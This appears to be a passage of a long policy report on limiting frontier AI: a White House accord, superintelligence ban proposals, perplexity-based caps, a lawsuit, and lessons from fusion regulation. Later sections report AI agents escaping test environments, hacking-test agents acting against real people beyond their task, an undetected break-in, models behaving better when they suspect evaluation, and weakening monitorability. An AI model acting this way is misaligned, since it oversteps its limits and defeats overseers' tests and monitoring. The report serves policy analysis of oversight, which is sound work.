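The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The companies also agreed on January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before there is a settled benchmark to measure against. A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

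In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the concern is sound. Illinois at least prohibits financial ties and requires auditors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

The accord is unlikely to displace the state laws. California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but a voluntary agreement is not obviously any of these. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes comparable independent audits. Congress could still override the states, and California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

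## Proposals to cap AI before it far exceeds human ability

The American state laws and the White House accord let each company decide how capable its models may become. Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and some of the companies' leaders have proposed limits that would apply more widely. Most of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built.

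### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform everyone at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories want a ban on developing it, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

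The call for a ban on AI superintelligence drew an unusual mix of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the group wanted a global ban, unlike the temporary pause requested in a 2023 open letter.

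Supporters also cited a survey in which 64 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be built until someone had proved it safe, or at least controllable, and 5 percent favored the current course of fast, unregulated development. A comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) gives the figures. People readily agree with "wait until it is safe", so the survey is better evidence of unease than of support for any particular law.

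The main argument against a ban predates the Statement. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI in 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They argued that because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more groups were trying, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, which can be useful even if it eventually fails.

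The Statement is also hard to apply. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or how the public would express its approval. Its definition describes a finished system, but a developer has to know before training whether a model is allowed. AI also improves unevenly. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it still did not outperform people at essentially everything.

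Enforcing a ban would therefore require something to measure. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for closing the "gates" to such systems, gives a worked example with limits of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. The American executive branch would first tell every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. The total for a distilled model would include the operations used to train the larger model it learned from, which the European Commission's guidelines leave out.

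Training compute has become a poorer guide to capability since then. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models would be at least ten times below the essay's limit, and perhaps below the threshold in the state laws too.

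### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were making some of the same arguments as the campaigners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow down together. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that a month later, caps on model intelligence were a main topic at the Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley.

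Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Three years after calling it unintuitively risky to stop superintelligence, they wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control of the future. They want laboratories to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want laboratories to agree that every laboratory must show its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each successive threshold.

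Proponents of a cap want to limit even well-behaved systems because a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted exactly what its makers intended, might still be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The safety frameworks instead address particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

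OpenAI wants all laboratories to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But Altman had also said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

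Altman, Brockman and Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. They wrote that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a threshold that a laboratory may not pass without evidence of adequate safeguards would be a real constraint. But it would be only as strong as the test for those safeguards, which OpenAI has not written.

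### What perplexity measures

Laboratories cannot agree on thresholds without a common scale. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which they called OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Pachocki had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

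Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

N is the number of tokens in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8. The natural logarithm of 1/8 is about −2.08, so the average is also about −2.08. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

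Giving one correct token a low probability can raise perplexity a lot. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, although it predicted the first token well.

Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

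One practical advantage of basing a limit on perplexity is that a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. It also forecasts fairly well how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better methods as well as more chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calling it a natural metric for many schemes to slow AI down.

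But the score can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting such research, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few models, so a laboratory that stopped at 0.70 would not know what danger it had avoided, or whether it had already reached it.

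OpenAI's own pretraining scores also barely changed for a long time. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with about the same score, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of it. Scores have fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so a limit set now might restrict progress sooner.

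### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To demonstrate this he compared loss with a capability index that Anthropic calculates, known as AECI, on which higher is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists these figures:

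| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is a serious problem for any limit based on loss alone.

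Kaplan also argued that developers could game the measure by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI uses a test set of its own internal source code. A developer near the limit on such a test could, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards by reinforcement learning. Its score would be worse, but the finished model might be just as good.

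His last objection is that a cap on loss would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to satisfy whatever grades it instead of doing what its developers wanted. The cap could therefore make AI harder to control.

Pachocki addressed some of this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He regards the later stages of training as mostly harnessing intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If he is right, a limit on pretraining loss would eventually limit the capability of any system built on the pretrained model. Judging by the figures for o3, this could take a long time, since developers gained at least 22 points while the quality of the pretrained model stayed nearly constant.

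Anthropic prefers to track three things at once: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. No single trick would improve all of these scores, but using several measures gives a company more room to argue about whether it has reached a limit. Kaplan did not propose a number either, and he called his evidence preliminary.

### Slowing the work instead of limiting the model

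Some proposals would restrict how quickly companies improve AI without capping how capable it may become. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield suggest limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models, through legislation or voluntary commitments. The limit would not cover work on safety or on giving outsiders access, so companies would have a reason to move chips to that work.

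It is hard to decide which work counts as capabilities research, because a company under pressure would relabel its research as safety work and the same experiment can serve both purposes. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. If the distinction proved too hard to enforce, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

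On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also delayed pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Unlike the OpenAI proposal, these commitments have numbers and dates. But two weeks is little time to discover a subtle problem in a model, and Anthropic can cancel the rule at any time.

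### The lawsuit to stop more advanced models

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which no legislature has done. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

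The best known of these laws, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it, which helps plaintiffs because California has no law against building a dangerous model. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organization can meet this test by showing it spent resources to counter the practice. The usual remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. The law does not provide for damages.

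The companies can reply that California already considered the subject and chose disclosure over prohibition in SB 53. Courts do not let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But SB 53 does not permit anyone to train anything, so this defense is not conclusive. Judges may also decline to use such a general law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, such as whether to halt frontier AI development. A court therefore seems unlikely to order a complete halt, though a narrower order is possible.

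The executives' warnings are useful evidence of what the companies knew. They mostly concern future systems, so they are weaker evidence that the companies are harming anyone now.

### Who would verify and enforce a limit

| Proposal | Who would verify | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Not specified by Altman and Brockman; Pachocki suggests that laboratories check one another's safety claims | Not specified by Altman and Brockman; Pachocki suggested auditors, governments or international bodies in September |
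| Kaplan's set of measures | Outside evaluators | Each company, voluntarily |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | The court, using evidence from both sides | The court, which can punish disobedience |

Published scores would not be enough to verify a limit on perplexity. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Laboratories also cut text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. An independent body would have to run each pretrained model on a test text it kept secret and measure loss per character instead of per token.

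That body would also need access to unreleased models. Anthropic's curve includes three, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI now admit to their offices could probably run such a test, but only if the companies agreed to it.

Enforcement is less settled. Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, which has no penalties. An agreement among competitors to limit their products might also raise antitrust problems, though as Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually.

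In 2023 Altman and his co-authors suggested an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect advanced AI projects, require audits and test whether the projects met safety standards. The 2026 essay names no such body, although the systems that Altman and Brockman want to limit are now much closer to being built.

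## Where the fusion approach fits AI and where it does not

Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear history, but rarely to fusion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They concern the atomic bomb, arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the safety of fission plants, and Hatz describes none on fusion licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers the NRC and the American regulators of aircraft and medicines as models for approving frontier AI, but for the NRC it refers to reactor licensing, which fusion companies worked hard to avoid.

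Fusion is a different kind of precedent because its regulators decided early and chose the lighter rules. Hatz argues that a nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because knowing that a policy would not transfer is helpful. Six conditions made the fusion approach reasonable, and AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Fusion power plant | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
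| Officials can bound the worst accident before anyone builds | Yes, from the tritium on site | No |
| A measurable quantity tracks the hazard | Tritium does, fairly well | Training compute does, poorly |
| An existing regulator can adapt its rules case by case | Yes | Only for particular uses |
| Harm stays near a site | Mostly | Only before release, and not always then |
| Designs change slowly | Over years | Over months |
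| Early rules replace heavier law | Yes | Rarely; most add new duties |

### Bounding the worst accident

British officials could estimate the worst dose from a fusion plant because the plant cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. If that amount changes, anyone who knows the new amount can scale up the old estimate in a few minutes.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and nothing in it limits its harm in the same way. The damage it can do depends on who runs it, how many copies they run and what those copies can access. The European Commission, like the British officials, disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, but it has no quantity from which to calculate the possible harm. The American state laws give figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, but these are the minimum harm that counts as a catastrophe, whereas fusion officials had an estimate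 of the maximum possible harm.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, compares AI with older safety-critical industries, whose systems often must meet a numerical standard of reliability. AI developers cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

Officials could treat narrow AI systems much as Britain treats fusion, because it is easier to describe their worst cases in advance. Anyone can describe the worst case of a program that can only return chess moves. The same is roughly true of a model that only reads X-rays, because it can harm only the patients whose scans it reads.

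### Finding something to measure

The amount of tritium in a fusion plant is a good guide to its danger because the radiation dose rises in proportion to the amount that escapes. This measure leaves out activated dust, but a regulator can use it to judge most of the risk to people nearby.

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent, though the experts whom California's governor convened after his 2024 veto accepted that it was a compromise. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds have to balance what policymakers care about against what they can measure, and most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line. The experts therefore wanted thresholds that officials could update easily. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the compute thresholds it compares leave out inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions. Even the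 analysts it cites who are more sympathetic to these thresholds want capability tests and monitoring after release as well. Perplexity also falls short because it does not indicate which dangerous skills a model will have.

The better argument for compute is that it can identify which models need closer scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a compute threshold for this purpose, so that officials look at a model before its risks appear in use. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centers and share their test results. France's tritium limit works in a similar way. It determines which sites the nuclear regulator examines, and the examination then establishes how dangerous they are. Compute cannot replace the American 1 rem test, which estimates the harm itself.

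### Regulators who can adapt

British and American regulators were already familiar with fusion experiments and similar machines when companies proposed power plants. ANS's *RIC panel discusses pathway to fusion commercialization* (2026) reports that a British regulator named Mayall told a conference panel in March 2026, "We don't really care too much on what the technology is", provided that it performs well on safety and the environment. He could be indifferent to the technology because his standards concern doses and discharges, and radiation harms people in the same way whichever machine produces it.

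AI has regulators like this for particular uses. An aviation authority can judge an autopilot, and a medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, by standards they already apply. But a general-purpose model is used in all these fields at once, and the dangers that most worry legislators, such as loss of control, fall largely outside them. The bodies that know the subject best are new, and the EU's AI Office is small. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, but it is a research organization inside a government department and cannot license anything.

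Several works in Hatz's review call for a single oversight body, and some propose that private firms audit a company's governance and security under public supervision while officials test the models that matter most for safety. This division is sensible, but the officials would have to learn the job while doing it, without decades of small and fairly harmless experiments to draw on.

### Harm at a distance

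The estimated radiation dose from a wrecked fusion plant falls steeply between one and ten kilometers from the site, so the people most at risk are those who live nearby. The regulator also knows where to send inspectors.

A frontier model is confined to a site only while its developer is training or testing it, and even then it can cause harm outside. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most testing around the start of October.

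After release, much depends on how people access the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall them. By contrast, someone who stole a tokamak design would still have to build the power plant. Hatz cites work on controlling AI chips the way governments control uranium. Supporters of that idea concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

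### How fast designs change

A fusion plant takes years to build, so a regulator can study the design during construction. A rule written in 2023 could still suit STEP when it opens in 2040. But the best AI systems become more capable from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while major legislation usually takes years.

A ten-year review, such as the one British ministers proposed for fusion and then dropped, would be useless at that speed. But fast change also lets regulators find out sooner whether a rule is wrong. They may not have evidence about the British fusion rules until plants run, whereas the weakness of the EU's compute threshold was clear within 18 months, as the number of models above it grew. Collingridge also wanted errors to be easy to correct, and AI rules do worse on that count, since the EU had still not moved its threshold by late 2026.

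### Early rules as relief and early rules as burden

The largest difference between the two cases is that fusion companies wanted early rules. In *Wanted* (2021), former NRC commissioners Merrifield and Lyons asked for a regulatory framework before any fusion device had produced usable energy. Companies supported the idea because regulators might otherwise have applied the law for fission reactors. According to *Part 53's Blind Spot*, a reactor license costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years, enough to threaten most fusion programs at their present stage.

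The byproduct route removed that threat. Morgan Lewis tells investors that it cuts the burdens of reactor licensing and makes fusion plants less risky to finance. Orrick considers what the proposed rule avoids as important as what it creates. The UK Government likewise wanted the industry to "plan with clarity and confidence".

AI developers, by contrast, do not need a government's permission to train or release a model in most places. They are subject to ordinary law on contracts, negligence, crime and consumer protection, and almost any AI-specific rule adds to their obligations. Britain hoped that its fusion rules would attract companies, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that AI companies might leave the British market if it imposed requirements they did not already meet. Strict national rules might then deny people the benefits of AI without doing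 much to reduce the risk worldwide.

AI developers sometimes have reason to want regulation. A single federal law could relieve American developers of several state laws. Companies backed the Illinois audit law, and OpenAI's leaders want common limits so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear how existing liability law applies to harm from AI, so companies might welcome a statute that settled the question even if it added duties. If a court ordered a halt to frontier development, or a legislature came close to a ban, developers would probably start asking for a licensing system, for the same reason that fusion companies asked for byproduct rules.

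For now, fusion is a precedent for deciding early, but officials decided on a partial exemption, so it does not show that an industry will accept early rules that add to its burdens. It also does not support having no special rules for AI, because the fusion rules are light only by comparison with those for fission. A fusion company in Tennessee must supply evidence and obtain a state license before it may operate. No AI developer in Europe or the United States faces any requirement as strict.

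### The near-term characteristics, rewritten for a frontier model

A developer planning its next frontier model could try to match each of the near-term characteristics that the NRC's staff listed for fusion machines.

| Fusion machine | Next frontier model | Could the developer show it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| It contains no fissile material, so no chain reaction is possible | The model cannot train a successor or copy itself without human approval | Partly, by controlling its access to chips and code |
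| Fusion stops in an accident without anyone intervening | The model stops acting if its monitoring fails | Mostly, by building and testing the shutdown system first |
| The structures need no active cooling after shutdown | Harm stops once the developer withdraws the model | Only if the weights never leave the developer's computers |
| A credible accident gives people nearby only low doses | Credible misuse or failure stays below a stated level of harm | No |
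| Fusion continues only while engineered equipment works | The model runs only on large, identifiable computers | Mostly, from the planned size of the model |
| Nobody could readily adapt it to make weapons material | Nobody could readily adapt it to help make weapons | Partly, by choosing the training data |

Most of what an AI developer could show in advance concerns the equipment and procedures around the model. The undisputed fusion claims come from physics, which a company can't change to save money, while the corresponding AI claims come from decisions that a company can reverse. It could publish the weights next year, or let agents run without supervision because customers ask for it. A regulator who relied on those claims would have to turn them into binding conditions.

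For the shutdown system, engineers can connect a model to its tools through a gateway that closes whenever a monitoring signal stops, and they can test the gateway with an older model before they train the new one. The test would show that the gateway works, but not that the new model has no other way out. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 did so through openings that the builders had missed.

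Weapons are also a mixed case. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. A developer can plan such filtering before training. But a capable model with access to a search engine could look up much of what it never learned, and another company with the weights could train the model further.

The low radiation dose expected from a credible accident was central to the case for light fusion rules, but an AI developer can show nothing useful about credible accidents before training a system.

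### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss quite accurately by extrapolating from smaller runs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, this method does not work for particular capabilities because of abrupt changes during training. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast specific behaviors directly, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. Abilities usually appear at similar stages in different training runs, but some runs differ a lot, so a forecast from one run is uncertain.

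*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026) tested such forecasts under unusually strict conditions. Researchers ran 466 training runs of a small system that displays "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorized its examples. By changing the training conditions, they shifted the moment of learning by a factor of about 100. They could forecast that moment for individual runs, with measured false-alarm rates. Several promising methods failed, however. Alarms based on one signal went off in runs that only resembled grokking. The features that kept false alarms down stopped working when the researchers intervened in the training, and one method that looked spectacular at first failed a confirmation test specified in advance.

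This is encouraging for small systems, but the method may not carry over to a frontier model. The forecasts also come during training, after much of the money has been spent. To use them, a regulator would need something like ITER's hold points, where the developer would pause training, test a saved copy of the model and continue only if the results were acceptable. Developers could also follow ITER's plan in a long training run, justifying each phase with evidence from the one before.

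Once a model exists, developers and outside evaluators can test it directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of such testing as "not fully mature", partly because a frontier model's abilities are broad and depend on context. Some testers also say they now get far less time to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

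### Testing a model that suspects a test

A tank of tritium leaks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is present, but evaluators of frontier models can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way when it is being tested. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

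A model can notice a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so whether the suspicion changes its behavior matters more. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity. According to results quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's reviewers connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

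An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large and can make a model look better behaved. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the share fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

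*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its scores if the stated purpose was right and lowered them if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line gave away part of the purpose. Test scores may therefore exaggerate the danger of some models and hide the danger of others, which makes them a weaker basis for a license than a calculated dose.

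### When light rules are the better choice

A simple model shows how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose that officials must choose between light and heavy rules before they know whether a technology is dangerous. Let p be the chance that the hazard is high. If it is high and the rules are light, society loses L. If it is low and the rules are heavy, society loses C through cost, delay and missed benefits. The other two combinations cost nothing. Light rules then have an expected loss of p × L, and heavy rules of (1 − p) × C, so light rules are better when

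p < C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 9, the limit is 1/10, so officials should accept light rules only if they think the chance of a high hazard is below 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for fusion or AI.

If a review trigger like the NRC's catches eight of every nine harms in time to prevent them, the loss falls from 9 to 1 and the limit rises to 1/2. Light rules are then better even if the hazard is almost as likely to be high as low. The table gives the limit for triggers of different quality, and for a second technology whose potential loss is eleven times greater.

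| Share of harm the trigger catches in time | Limit on p when L = 9 | Limit on p when L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Eight-ninths | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 99 percent | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A trigger that catches half of the harm raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.18. Where the possible loss is very large, the trigger has to be almost perfect to justify light rules.

If false alarms brought in heavy rules half of the time when the hazard was low, the limit for the eight-ninths trigger would drop from 0.50 to 0.33. The model also assumes that heavy rules prevent all of the harm. If they prevented only half, the limit without any trigger would rise from 0.10 to 0.18, because the rules would provide less safety for the same cost. This supports the British worry that strict rules in one country would leave most of the world's risk in place.

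Fusion does well in this model. The estimate of the worst accident puts an upper limit on L, the physics makes a small p plausible, and the NRC's trigger, though vaguely worded, can apply to a dangerous design before it is built.

### Would anyone catch the harm in time?

For AI, the trigger usually has to respond to something a model has already done. Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how long it can take to find out. It found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, its outside evaluator, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

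Anthropic did not notice a break-in by one of its AI models for about seven months. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic deserves credit for searching so widely and publishing the result, and a request from outsiders helped it find the incident. But a trigger that fires seven months after an incident would have missed several generations of models.

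Detection may also be getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In the decision model, the share of harm that a trigger catches would then fall while the possible loss grows. With fusion, that share should rise as operators gain experience running plants.

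Triggers have worked in some cases. OpenAI's framework led it to add safeguards before releasing Astra, and the company shelved a later model after internal tests went badly. In both cases OpenAI ran the tests before customers had the model, when a trigger is most likely to work.

The type of harm also matters. A hacked company can often restore its systems and fix the vulnerability, and the attack leaves traces. Someone who used a model to help develop a pathogen might leave no sign until people fell ill. If the model ran on its developer's computers, officials who learned of a danger could order the developer to restrict it the same day, but such an order would not help if the weights had been published. A light regime with triggers is therefore much easier to defend for models that a developer can switch off.

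### The case for early rules with triggers

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the best-known argument for acting early, in the Science article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They expected AI to advance too quickly for governments to write laws after the danger became clear. They wanted governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. They also argued that governments should be ready to license the most dangerous systems, and that developers should have to show that their systems were safe. Until such laws existed, they wanted companies to commit to adopting specific safeguards if their models reached specific abilities. The safety frameworks follow this last recommendation.

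In the decision model, this is an argument that p and L are both large enough to make unconditional light rules a bad choice, while a trigger avoids imposing heavy rules unnecessarily. Later evidence has strengthened this argument. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI doubted in September 2026 that the industry could responsibly keep up its pace for long. A company that sells frontier models has little commercial reason to exaggerate such doubts.

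Early action can also matter for political reasons. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed placing atomic energy under international control. They considered proposals that would have looked naive at other times, but most of these failed once the Cold War set in. Supporters of AI rules can reasonably fear that their own opportunity will be short.

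The word "automatically" is the weak point. Both fusion triggers depend on someone's judgment, so neither is automatic. An automatic rule needs a measurement that the regulated company cannot dispute or manipulate. For dangerous abilities, the available measurements come from tests, and the results can change when a model picks up signs that it is being tested.

Governments can still prepare without settling on the final rule. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, define anticipatory governance as a society's capacity to sense signals about an emerging technology, make sense of them and act. They are writing about AI inside nuclear plants and propose an observatory to collect such signals. For frontier models, this would mean funding incident reports, inspectors and access to unreleased models, which would raise the share of harm that a trigger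 can catch. They also warn that the nuclear industry has a history of capturing its regulators, so whoever collects the signals needs to be independent of those promoting the technology.

### The case against rules for speculative systems

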